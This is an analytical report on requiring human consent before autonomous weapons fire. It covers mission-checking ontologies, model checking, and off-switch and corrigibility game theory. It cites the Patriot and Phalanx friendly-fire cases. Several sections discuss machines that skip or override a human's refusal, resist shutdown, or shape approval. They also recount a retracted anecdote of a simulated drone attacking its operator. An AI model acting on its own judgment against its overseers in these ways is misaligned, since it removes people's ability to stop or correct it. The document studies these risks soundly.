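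A mission in this style is a chart of goals. Each goal has exits, and each exit leads to another goal or to the end of the mission. The group's standard example has five goals, in which a vehicle searches one area, takes a sample there, searches a second area, meets another vessel and goes home. If each goal can only succeed or fail, there are 18 possible sequences of outcomes. An officer could go through all of them by hand before approving the mission, which nobody could do with the reasoning program on Phoenix.

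In the 2010s, the group added a third exit for cases in which continuing would violate a constraint. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2017) write in *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* that this exit can mean that finishing the current phase would be unethical, that time has run out, or that the vehicle cannot determine whether it has succeeded or failed. Their examples of constraints include no-fly zones, time limits and permission prerequisites.

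Three exits suit a request for consent because the person can say yes, say no, or not answer. If the goal is to get the commander's approval, a yes can take the success exit, a no the failure exit, and silence the constraint exit. The designer then has to decide what happens in each case. With only two exits, silence would have to share one with yes or no.

Permission can also be required for as long as a system pursues a goal. *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) includes a chart of a mission in which robots defend a merchant ship from pirates in small boats. Before the robots may use lethal force, a human must confirm whether each nearby vessel is friend, foe, neutral or unknown. Starting warnings and escalating them are separate decisions. The attack repeats in a loop only while lethal force is "still authorized". Unlike Arkin's rule, the mission also includes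 a step for new instructions during the attack, when humans who are watching may interrupt it. If a robot has lost radio contact, however, "still authorized" can only mean that it has received no cancellation.

Before launch, a reasoning program also checks the orders for contradictions. The group first writes each mission in its Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, which people and machines can both read, and translates it into an ontology, a formal vocabulary with rules about how the concepts relate. The rules require, for example, that a mission start with exactly one goal and that each exit lead to no more than one next goal.

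The most useful rules for consent concern what the vehicle can do. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes two properties, one for the goals a vehicle can carry out and one for the constraints whose violation it can recognise. A mission is valid for a vehicle only if the vehicle can handle all the mission's goals and constraints. So if an attack requires a commander's permission, a vehicle that cannot receive the answer should fail the check before it leaves port.

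### The hospital ship

In the hardest of the group's four test missions, enemy agents secretly board a hospital ship and hide transmitters that imitate a hostile warship's signals. A swarm of small armed aircraft guarding the area picks up the signals. In the first version of the mission, the swarm immediately attacks the hospital ship, which Brutzman and colleagues describe as a war crime. In the second version, the aircraft first identify what is around them and ask a commander to confirm the counterattack. The commander refuses, and the aircraft search for the intruders instead.

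Brutzman (2020) wrote the second version as machine-readable orders in *HospitalShipEmDecoy3.Defender.EthicalControlOODA.xml*. The table follows the links in the version of 16 February 2020. A dash means the orders give no separate link for failure. Every goal before the last also has an exception link, the constraint exit, which leads directly to goal 99.

| Goal | Content | Next if it succeeds | Next if it fails |
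| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | Set the signal strength that triggers a response | 22 | 22 |
| 22 | Activate the swarm | 23 | – |
| 23 | Receive threat signals | 24 | – |
| 24 | Move to the threat | 27 | – |
| 25 | Identify friend, foe, neutral or unknown | 26 | 26 |
| 26 | Ask the commander to confirm the counterattack | 27 | 36 |
| 27 | Attack | 99 | – |
| 36 | Attack denied, fall back | 37 | – |
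| 37 | Search for intruders | 99 | – |
| 99 | Proceed to recovery | End | End |

Goal 24 should lead to goal 25, where the swarm identifies the ship, but it leads to goal 27. Starting from goal 21, the swarm therefore goes through goals 22, 23 and 24 and then attacks without identifying the ship or contacting the commander. No link leads to goal 25, so goals 25, 26, 36 and 37 can never run. The swarm follows the same five steps as in the version the scenario was written to warn against.

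A default rule makes the fault slightly worse. According to Brutzman and McGhee, when orders define no failure link for a goal, the mission follows the success link even if the goal fails. A swarm that failed to reach the threat would therefore also go on to attack. The same default would be dangerous at any request for consent. If Brutzman had left out the failure link at goal 26, a commander's refusal would have led to the attack.

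The wrong link in this research file is almost certainly a slip, because the goal titles and mission description make the intention clear. Changing 27 to 25 in the success link of goal 24 would fix it, and the only way into goal 27 would then be a yes at goal 26. The mistake is still instructive because the file contains a correctly labelled human checkpoint, with sensible exits for yes and no, and a reader would have to follow the links to discover that it does nothing.

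The repaired orders would still leave some questions about consent open. The swarm moves on to goal 26 whether or not the identification succeeded, and the orders do not specify what information the commander receives. The request has no time limit, although the search for intruders is limited to 6,000 seconds. An unanswered request could leave the swarm waiting unless another part of the system imposed a limit. The attack goal also has no machine-readable target. A text description mentions a terrorist boat, but goal 24 sends the swarm to the hospital ship. What the commander had approved would depend on how the lower-level software chose the target.

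### Proving that nothing fires without a yes

Model checking automates the search for mistakes like this one. An engineer describes the system as a set of states and the possible moves between them, and writes down a property that should always hold. The checker explores every state the system can reach. If it finds a violation, it returns the steps that led there. For the hospital-ship orders, it would return 21, 22, 23, 24, 27.

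The properties use temporal logic, which adds ideas such as "always" and "since" to ordinary logic. The simplest version of the consent requirement is

□(release → consent),

where the box means "at every moment" and the arrow means "only if". At every moment of every possible run, a release may occur only if consent is present. The exclusive-or rule fails in its third row, provided that "consent" means a yes to the particular attack.

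The engineer also has to define when consent is present. If it is enough that someone once said yes, the property permits an attack an hour after the person has changed their mind. A better version is

□(release → (¬withdrawn S yes)),

where ¬ means "not" and S means "since". A release may then occur only if somebody has said yes and nobody has withdrawn it since. A full definition of valid consent would also cover who gave it, for which target and until when.

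The result can depend on how finely the engineer divides time. If the model treats each pass through Arkin's loop as a single instant, and authorisation before the mission counts as consent, the loop satisfies the requirement that the robot attack only with consent that has not been withdrawn. If the model allows other events during a pass, the checker will find a run in which a commander withdraws authorisation while the robot is searching for a release point and the robot attacks anyway. Both results are mathematically correct, but the first would give false assurance about a real robot.

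A weapon that never fires satisfies both properties, so the engineer also needs to check that at least one run reaches the attack with valid consent. The ontology of Brutzman and colleagues supports a similar pair of checks: that no possible run of a mission breaks a constraint, and that at least some runs might achieve the goals.

The ontology can miss errors in a mission's orders because its language allows for facts that nobody has listed. Suppose a rule states that every attack goal has some permission attached, and the orders contain an attack with none. A person would call that an error, but the reasoning program may infer that an unnamed permission exists. The language also allows two names to refer to one thing. If a mission may have only one approving officer and the orders list two, the program may infer that they are the same person. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge both kinds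 of unexpected inference and were exploring another language to avoid them.

The group's published rules require every goal in a mission to be reachable from the first, and a checker that enforced this rule would reject the hospital-ship orders. But in August 2020, Brutzman and colleagues still listed demonstrating the method on all the missions, including the ontology checks, as future work.

Clearances from air traffic control can be written in the same form. Suppose that the software flying an uncrewed aircraft must not let it taxi without permission. The property is then

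□(taxi → clearance).

If the software records each clearance as an entry in a database, a proof of this property shows only that the aircraft will not taxi unless the database contains a clearance. That entry could still be one that no air traffic controller gave, or one meant for another aircraft with a similar call sign.

The same limit applies to weapons. A model represents consent as a variable, and the proof covers only what the program does with that variable. Engineers can add authentication to the model and prove that only a message with the right digital signature counts as consent, but the proof would still assume that the right person controls the key.

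Sensors raise a similar difficulty. Brutzman and colleagues assume that a robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognise when it is about to break a constraint, and they leave the conditions for a goal's success or failure outside the model. A proof can therefore show that the swarm will identify a ship before attacking it, but not that the identification will be right. Goals such as searching or identifying may also contain loops that nobody can test exhaustively. The group handles these with time limits, which keep the mission moving but don't guarantee a correct answer.

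No property of this kind covers the person's judgement either. Engineers could require a delay between the request and the answer, or make the commander open the image first, and a model checker could verify both. The commander could still open the image, look away until the delay had passed and approve the attack on the hospital ship without violating any property in the proof.

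## Consent weighed against other goals

In Arkin's governor, a missing authorisation stops an attack no matter how valuable the target is. Many automated systems instead score each available action by how good its results are likely to be, and take the action with the highest score. A designer can make consent part of the score by subtracting points for acting without it. The system then weighs consent against everything else that earns points.

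### A penalty is a price

Suppose that holding fire scores 0, that an attack has an expected gain of G points, and that firing without consent costs P points. Firing without consent then scores G − P, so the system does it whenever

G > P.

If the patrol aircraft earns 20 points for each rocket launcher it destroys and loses 50 for firing without consent, its behaviour depends on the size of the convoy.

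| Launchers in the convoy | Score for firing without consent | With the penalty | With a consent gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −30 | holds | holds |
| 2 | −10 | holds | holds |
| 3 | 10 | fires | holds |
| 30 | 550 | fires | holds |

The aircraft would fire on the longer convoys even if the operator had refused, because the program deducts the same 50 points for a refusal as for silence. If the penalty were raised to 1,000 points, a convoy of 51 launchers would still outweigh it. Under a consent gate, the program first discards every attack that lacks consent and then compares the scores of the remaining actions, so the 550 points never enter the comparison.

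A penalty larger than any possible gain has the same effect as a gate. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) proves a related result for an AI agent that can either act or ask a human supervisor. Under a mild condition, a large enough penalty for safety violations leads to the same safe behaviour as requiring safety outright. But the designer has to know how large the penalty must be. If a software fault credits one target with 10,000 points, a penalty of 1,000 will not prevent the shot. A very large penalty can also make the aircraft ignore genuine orders. If the penalty is a million points and there is one chance in a thousand that a yes is counterfeit, the expected penalty is 1,000 points, which outweighs the gain from destroying a single launcher, so the aircraft will not fire even when the order is genuine.

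In a conference summary quoted by Willison (2023), Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force describes a simulated drone that was rewarded in training for destroying missile sites and attacked the operator who kept refusing it permission. This was a thought experiment. According to an update in The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said that the Air Force had never run such an experiment.

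Requiring an operator's consent before a missile is fired does not remove every incentive to get around the operator. A system that maximises a score can still gain points by making approval more likely, for example by sending the operator the most convincing image instead of the most informative one. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about a similar difficulty with shutdown buttons. They suggest that an agent can meet seemingly harmless conditions and still, in many cases, try to stop people from pressing the button or get them to press it, even when doing so sets back its other goals.

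### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a machine that has a reason to defer although nobody has put a price on consent. Its goal is to benefit a particular person, but it is uncertain how much a proposed action would benefit her. The benefit, U, may be positive or negative. The machine has three moves:

- It can act, which yields U.
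- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and defer to the person, who knows U and either allows the action or switches the machine off.

If the person judges correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger, written max(U,0). For every possible value of U, this is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages, so

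E[max(U,0)] ≥ max(E[U],0),

where E means the expected value. The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two moves. If U might be positive and might be negative, deferring is strictly better.

For example, suppose the vehicle on the road is a launcher with probability 0.9 and a water tanker with probability 0.1. Destroying it is worth +10 if it is a launcher and −40 if it is a tanker.

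| Move | Calculation | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |

The difference of 4 between acting and deferring is the expected harm the operator prevents by refusing to let the aircraft fire on a tanker. In this model, the operator's consent is valuable only for the information it carries about U.

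### A person who makes mistakes

Now suppose that the operator gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever vehicle it is. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 40 = 9 − 13e.

Once e exceeds 4/13, or about 0.31, deferring is worth less than the 5 points from acting, and the machine fires without asking.

The operator error rate above which the machine stops asking for consent is also the rate above which it would overrule a refusal, if it could. When an operator with an error rate of 0.31 says no, the probability that the vehicle is a launcher falls only from 90% to 80%. At 80%, firing breaks even, because the expected gain (0.8 × 10) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 40). With a less reliable operator, the expected value of firing is positive even after a refusal.

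The two kinds of mistake have different effects. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula with separate error rates for good and bad actions. If the operator refuses good attacks at rate r and approves bad ones at rate a, deferring in the example is worth 9 − 9r − 4a. If she approves everything, deferring is worth 5, the same as acting without asking. She then adds no safety, and the machine would do better to act unasked if asking had even a slight drawback. The machine would also do better to act unasked if she refused more than four in nine good attacks, even if she never approved a bad one and so would prevent every strike on a tanker.

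The threshold also falls as the machine's estimate approaches certainty.

| Estimated probability of a launcher | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which the machine acts unasked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 5 | 9 | 31% |
| 95% | 7.5 | 9.5 | 17% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 3.9% |
| 99.9% | 9.95 | 9.99 | 0.4% |

In the last row, an operator who is right 99.5% of the time is not reliable enough for the machine to ask her. Experiments would have to measure how often real operators err, but few could meet that standard in a hurry. The calculation also assumes that the 99.9% is accurate. If the image software is overconfident about tankers, the machine will stop asking in just the cases where the operator could have corrected it.

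Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should sometimes not defer to a person. They say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show an off switch to a toddler travelling alone. They also do not recommend making machines as uncertain as possible, because a machine benefits the person less when it is more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In their simulations, this loss was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from.

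In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show that when people make mistakes, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows literal orders. They still suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience, partly because a robot may have the wrong model of what a person cares about.

### Errors in the machine's own model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the off-switch result fails if programmers make a mistake in the machine's goals. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In one case in ten, a programmer has reversed a sign, and the robot values the −50 outcome at +54.

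The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human says. This leads to the loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no case can yield more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human orders. Adding an off switch changes nothing if the robot calculates whether to obey it. If engineers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys that order. This strategy yields 1 from each sound robot and 0 from each faulty one, an average of 0.9.

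Even the hard-coded switch fails if the faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey also considers giving the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then a sound robot would shut down too and be of no use. He recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, attached to a system with no incentive to remove it. In this report's terms, that is a consent gate combined with a limit on what the system may gain by evading it.

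Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*, add that the original proof assumes a single round. Suppose a machine has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth +1. It proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut down. The machine learns that this action is bad, but it can expect to gain more by staying on and proposing the other action than by obeying. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this particular problem, because an order to shut down then implies that the human sees no action better than shutting down. In a comment on Carey's objection, Gleave says that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, but concedes that some are more fragile than others.

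The machine may also act without asking even when its model is correct. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) imagines an assistant program, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for a user, Alice. The booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. The advantage is so small that Rob should book without asking if Alice's answers are misleading more than about 1.2% of the time. An answer could mislead because of a noisy microphone, or because Alice is deceiving herself about what she wants.

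Neth also points out that hearing an answer differs from deferring to it. If Rob could listen to Alice and then do whatever it calculated was best, listening would never lower the expected value. But if her answers were misleading 2% of the time, Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. A weapon built this way would ask for consent before every shot and fire even if consent was refused.

One reply is that a machine is right not to defer to unreliable answers. Neth agrees that this can be rational if the machine's initial probabilities are reasonable. However, the off-switch approach was attractive because designers would not need to specify human preferences correctly. Specifying the right probabilities over those preferences is presumably just as hard. Another reply is that failures to defer would be rare. Neth answers that a single irreversible act could be catastrophic, and that misleading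 answers are common enough that the failures would not be very rare.

### Knowledge that only one side has

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that the machine's best choice can then be to act without asking, even when the person makes no mistakes and asking carries no penalty.

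In one example, a user wants an assistant program to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, the user's best policy is to say yes only on version 2.0, which gives an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, partly because the user can now infer from a request that the code is modern.

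This argument against asking is weaker than it looks. If the assistant could say which code it had, the user would approve only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove in general that always deferring is optimal when the machine can communicate everything it has observed. But partial improvements can make it best for the assistant to ask less often. In a variant of the example, showing the user the full version number instead of only its first digit has this effect, even though it raises the average from 1 to 4/3.

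Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds a cost for asking. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf, and its sensors detect a broken bracket that the human operator cannot see. The grasp is worth −840 on average with a broken bracket and +430 with a sound one. The operator knows only that 30% of such proposals are hazardous, so she estimates the value at

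0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

and would approve. Asking costs 100 and would not change the outcome, so the robot goes ahead without asking and will probably bring the stack down. If the two had agreed that a request meant danger, the operator would have stopped the grasp. Tong's model doesn't let the robot cancel its own proposal, so the example overstates the risk for machines that can.

A weapon that requires human consent to fire sends a request before every shot, so a request alone cannot serve as a warning. The operator needs to see the machine's evidence, including any evidence against the attack.

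### What a strict gate costs

The main argument against a gate is that people or property may be harmed while the machine waits. In the launcher example, the +10 includes the lives saved in the village. If a perfect judge leaves a fraction n of requests unanswered, the gate yields 9 × (1 − n) points on average. This is less than the 5 points from acting without asking when more than four in nine requests go unanswered. Some decisions leave no time to ask, such as the millisecond stock trading that Wängberg and colleagues mention.

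Asking for consent also takes up the person's attention. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before picking up each mug or rinsing each plate. The robot would probably never do anything its owner disliked, but it would be practically useless. This is a weaker objection to requiring consent only for missile launches, which are rarer than household chores and irreversible.

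Obedience also does not ensure a good result. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) treats deference as a value in its own right and argues that responsiveness to human control is logically independent of net benefit to humans. A machine can do harm by obeying bad orders, or do good while ignoring everyone.

A gate is most useful when the machine's estimates may be wrong. Suppose the operator errs 40% of the time. If the machine's estimates are right, the gate yields 9 − 13 × 0.4 = 3.8 on average, 1.2 less than acting without asking. But if the image software is badly calibrated, and only 60% of the vehicles it rates at 90% are launchers, acting without asking yields −10 on average, while the gate yields −2.8 with the same operator. If the software is either correct or wrong by this amount, the gate is better whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds one in seven.

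This calculation also weighs consent against other goals, but the designers make it before the mission and can allow for software faults. An aircraft that weighs a penalty in flight has to rely on an estimate that may be wrong.

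## Consent given in advance, and silence taken as consent

A commander who expects to lose contact with an armed aircraft can consent to its attacks before it takes off. The aircraft then doesn't have to wait for an answer, but the commander has consented without seeing the target. Under management by exception, the system treats the operator's silence as consent.

### What a consent record must contain

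When an operator approves a shot at a vehicle on her screen, most of the details are clear from the situation. She means that vehicle, at that moment, with the missile the aircraft is carrying. If she consents hours earlier, she has to state those details explicitly. Suppose the commander of the patrol aircraft fills in the following record before take-off.

| Entry | The commander's answer | What could happen if it were blank |
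| --- | --- | --- |
| Who consents | The duty commander, by name and digital signature | Anyone with access to the computer could authorise an attack |
| Target type | Rocket launchers of one model | The software's own categories would decide |
| Weapon | The small missile | The aircraft could use a bomb where she had pictured a missile |
| Area | Four kilometres of road north of a bridge | The aircraft could follow a launcher into a town |
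| Start and expiry | 14:00 to 14:40 | The consent would outlast the information behind it |
| Number of shots | One | One error in the software could cause many strikes |
| Conditions | No other vehicle or person within 50 metres | Bystanders would make no difference |
| Withdrawal | A stop message on either of two radio channels | She could not change her mind |

A consent gate that uses this record lets the aircraft fire weapon w at object x at time t only if

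w is allowed AND x is the right type AND x is in the area AND start ≤ t < expiry AND shots remain AND the conditions hold AND nobody has withdrawn the consent.

The aircraft can check the signature once, when it loads the record. It has to repeat the other tests up to the moment of launch, for the same reason that Arkin's loop needed a second check just before the word "engage".

Advance consent that expires too late can do a lot of harm. Suppose the commander signs because of a report that a launcher will use the road. The chance that it passes is 50% in the first hour and halves in each later hour. The software recognises 90% of launchers, but it also mistakes one ordinary lorry in 1,000 for a launcher, and 40 lorries pass every hour.

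| Hour | Expected launchers matched | Expected lorries matched | Share of matches that are launchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 92% |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.04 | 85% |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.04 | 58% |
| 6 | 0.014 | 0.04 | 26% |

By the sixth hour neither the software nor the consent has changed, yet about three matches in four are lorries.

The limit on shots guards against a different problem, repeated errors. These figures are calculated as if each false match were an isolated accident, but software that mistakes one milk tanker for a launcher will probably mistake the next one too. A limit of one shot gives somebody the chance to look at the result before the aircraft repeats the error.

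### A towed launcher and a lost link

At 14:20 the aircraft finds a launcher of the right model, but a civilian recovery truck is towing the launcher because it has broken down. The commander did not think about towing when she set the conditions, but the aircraft holds fire because the truck counts as another vehicle within 50 metres. If she had written "no cars or buses within 50 metres", the aircraft would have fired. She can protect people she did not foresee only by wording the conditions broadly, which will also block some attacks she would have wanted.

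At 14:25 the radio link fails. Two minutes later, friendly troops capture a second launcher and start driving it back to their own lines. The launcher is the right model, inside the area and alone on the road. The commander hears of the capture and sends a stop message, which never arrives. She has withdrawn her consent, but the aircraft's copy of the record still shows that consent as valid. What the aircraft does next depends on the rule its designers chose for a lost link.

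| Rule | If the launcher is still hostile | If friendly troops have captured it | What an enemy gains by jamming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold fire and keep watching | No strike unless the link returns | No strike | The weapon is harmless while the jamming lasts |
| Return to base | No strike | No strike | The aircraft leaves the area |
| Continue under the record | Strike | Strike on friendly troops | Nothing, though the commander can no longer stop the attack |

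If a weapon holds fire after losing its link, someone must also decide what happens when the link comes back, as the Department of Defense's 2007 safety guide warned. It is safest for the loss of the link to end the consent, so that the commander has to give it again. Many small attack drones cannot return, so if they do not attack, they must either crash with a live warhead or destroy themselves in the air.

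Continuing may be reasonable for a short time. Take the values from the off-switch example, +10 for destroying a hostile launcher and −40 for a wrong strike, and let w be the chance that the strike has become wrong since the link failed. Continuing is then worth

10(1 − w) − 40w = 10 − 50w,

which is positive while w is below 0.2. If w rises by one percentage point a minute, continuing is better than holding for the first 20 minutes. But the designer has to guess w in advance, and in a fast-moving battle it can jump from nearly 0 to 1 when soldiers climb into a captured launcher.

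Another arrangement treats silence as refusal. The commander's console sends a renewal every minute, and the consent lapses if one fails to arrive, so the aircraft could launch for at most about a minute after its last renewal. This is the radio equivalent of holding down a bomb-release button. It would give "still authorized", the condition in Brutzman and McGhee's pirate mission, a definite meaning when a robot has lost contact. However, an enemy can cancel the consent by jamming the link. If the console sends the renewals automatically, they show only that the console and the radio work. If the commander has to press a key every minute, she may come to do it without thinking.

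The last problem arises at 14:39:50, when a hostile launcher appears alone on the road. The missile needs 15 seconds to reach it and would hit five seconds after the consent expires at 14:40. The record should therefore state whether the expiry applies to launch or to impact. If the commander chose 14:40 because an aid convoy will enter the road then, the expiry must apply to impact, and the last permissible launch is at 14:39:45. With a working link she could extend the time, but an extension is a new consent and needs fresh information about the road.

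### When silence counts as a yes

Silence can count as agreement. The political philosopher A. John Simmons gave the example of a chairman who announces a new time for a meeting and asks for objections. Simmons argued that for silence to count, people must know that they are being asked to agree, have a reasonable time and an easy way to object, and not face severe consequences for objecting.

An operator who supervises a weapon by exception may meet none of these conditions. She may not have noticed the announcement, or the veto window may be too short. If the weapon is defending her own position, a mistaken objection could kill her. A designer can address the first problem by adding a key that the operator presses to confirm she has seen the target. The weapon would attack only if she pressed the key and then let the veto window run out.

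### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, can work by consent in its semi-automatic mode or by exception in its automatic mode. John Hawley, a psychologist and former air-defence officer, describes both modes in a 2017 paper for the think tank CNAS. US Patriot units fought 11 engagements in the Iraq war of 2003. Nine were successful against ballistic missiles, and the other two shot down friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

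The first of these aircraft was a British Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at the battery. The system sent an electronic identification request and received no reply. The crew, which had about a minute to decide, fired at the aircraft.

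The battery's crew had much less information than the symbol implied. The computer had compared the aircraft's flight path with criteria based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, although the threat from Iraq was much narrower. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the Tornado's crew had no warning of it. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted identification codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

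According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew launched the missile, so this was not a case of a machine taking silence as consent to fire. The summary describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was largely cut off from headquarters. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, as reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

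The crew consented to destroy an incoming missile, and would surely have refused to destroy a Tornado. Their consent was attentive and deliberate, but it did not meet Singh's criterion that the person's beliefs be true. Their training also discouraged them from using the minute they had, because it taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting could have corrected their mistake without any further deliberation.

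Other people had, in effect, consented earlier by setting the classification criteria and writing rules that let the battery fire on anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. Together, the criteria and rules authorised an attack on anything that flew like such a missile and did not identify itself, which unintentionally included a Tornado with a broken transponder.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile. The command centre was acting on the batteries' reports, so it was not an independent check. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the official summary did not explain why the batteries made the error.

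In the passage NBC News quotes, the command centre ordered the targeted battery to "launch status", and two interceptors launched. In semi-automatic mode, that order would ready the launchers and leave the crew to decide whether to fire. In automatic mode, readiness can be the last condition for firing, in which case the same order causes a launch. An officer could give it believing that someone still had to make the final decision.

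SpaceNews reported that a Pentagon advisory panel later found that Patriot had too much autonomy and that troops should have had a larger role in choosing targets. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) describes an Army briefing that recommended running the system manually and reported that it had positively identified too few aircraft in earlier exercises. Manual operation alone would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew that shot it down made the decision to launch. The crew needed working identification codes, a link to headquarters and training on false alarms.

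### Authorising a mode on a warship

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many navies use against missiles that have got past a ship's other defences, is effective only over the last kilometre or two of a missile's approach. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers 1.5 kilometres in five seconds. Crews can operate the gun manually, but against such a target they generally need the automatic mode, in which the gun finds, tracks and fires at anything that meets its criteria for an incoming threat. The crew consents to the use of this mode, without anyone approving each burst.

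A crew that sets its ship's defensive gun to fire automatically gives advance consent with an unusually narrow scope. The gun engages fast objects approaching the ship, within a few kilometres, mostly over open water. The crew can withdraw consent with a switch on board, which jamming cannot block, and a wrong decision endangers them too. Patriot's automatic mode involves the same kind of consent, but its missiles reach tens of kilometres, into airspace that friendly aircraft may be using.

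Consent given in advance can go wrong even when it is narrow. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips, to confuse an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and a few rounds hit the Missouri. The frigate's crew had agreed only to defend their ship against missiles. Limiting the directions in which the gun could fire would have prevented this, if someone had updated the limits as the ships moved.

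### Kate Devitt's advance control directive

In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt (2023) proposes an advance control directive, a fuller document than the consent record above. She named it after the advance care directives in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. It would govern a machine when humans cannot intervene because events move too fast, too many machines are acting at once, or so little happens for so long that their attention fails.

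The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. They would rehearse the mission in simulation at a speed that people can follow. They would slow the simulation down for a fast cyber-defence system, to work through each decision, and speed it up for an uncrewed submarine on a long patrol. They would use these rehearsals to set the conditions under which the machine may take each action. On the mission, the machine would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive, carry out the authorised response and keep a log for the commander.

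Devitt lists nine items for such a directive to include:

1. a description of the machine and its weaknesses
2. the terrain, weather and other circumstances that suit it
3. the authorised missions and their parameters
4. the legal and policy framework
5. the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
6. who is responsible for what, including the manufacturer
7. safety procedures
8. plans for recovering a damaged machine
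9. records for later review

The list covers responsibility and evidence better than the eight-entry record does. It does not specify an expiry time, a limit on shots or a means of withdrawal, although the mission parameters could include all three.

The medical comparison supports a demanding procedure, in which the signature matters less than how well the signer was informed. A care directive carries more legal weight if the patient had repeated, well-informed conversations with experts than if she discussed the matter once. Devitt argues that, similarly, a commander who received only part of the relevant information has not decided freely enough to be morally responsible for the result.

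Devitt also cites extensive evidence from medicine that care directives have little connection with the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility beforehand. She replies that designers can limit a machine to a few well-understood functions, and that it will not revise or depart from what the commander authorised. Limiting its functions helps, but obedience helps much less, because the trouble in hospitals is largely that circumstances have changed, and an aircraft that follows the record exactly at 14:27 still attacks the captured launcher.

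The comparison with a patient's directive fails because the patient consents only for herself. Her directive has authority because it concerns her own body, and she typically uses it to refuse treatment. A commander's directive authorises force against other people, who have not agreed to it. The closest medical parallel may be a relative who decides for an unconscious patient, but the relative has to follow the patient's wishes or interests, while a commander does not act on behalf of the people in the launcher.

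Devitt considers a related objection, that commanders might take the process less seriously because they do not put themselves at risk. She answers that they risk legal and moral responsibility, as well as moral injury, the lasting distress of having caused or allowed a wrong. Those risks give commanders reason to prepare carefully, but not a right to consent on behalf of the people they attack.

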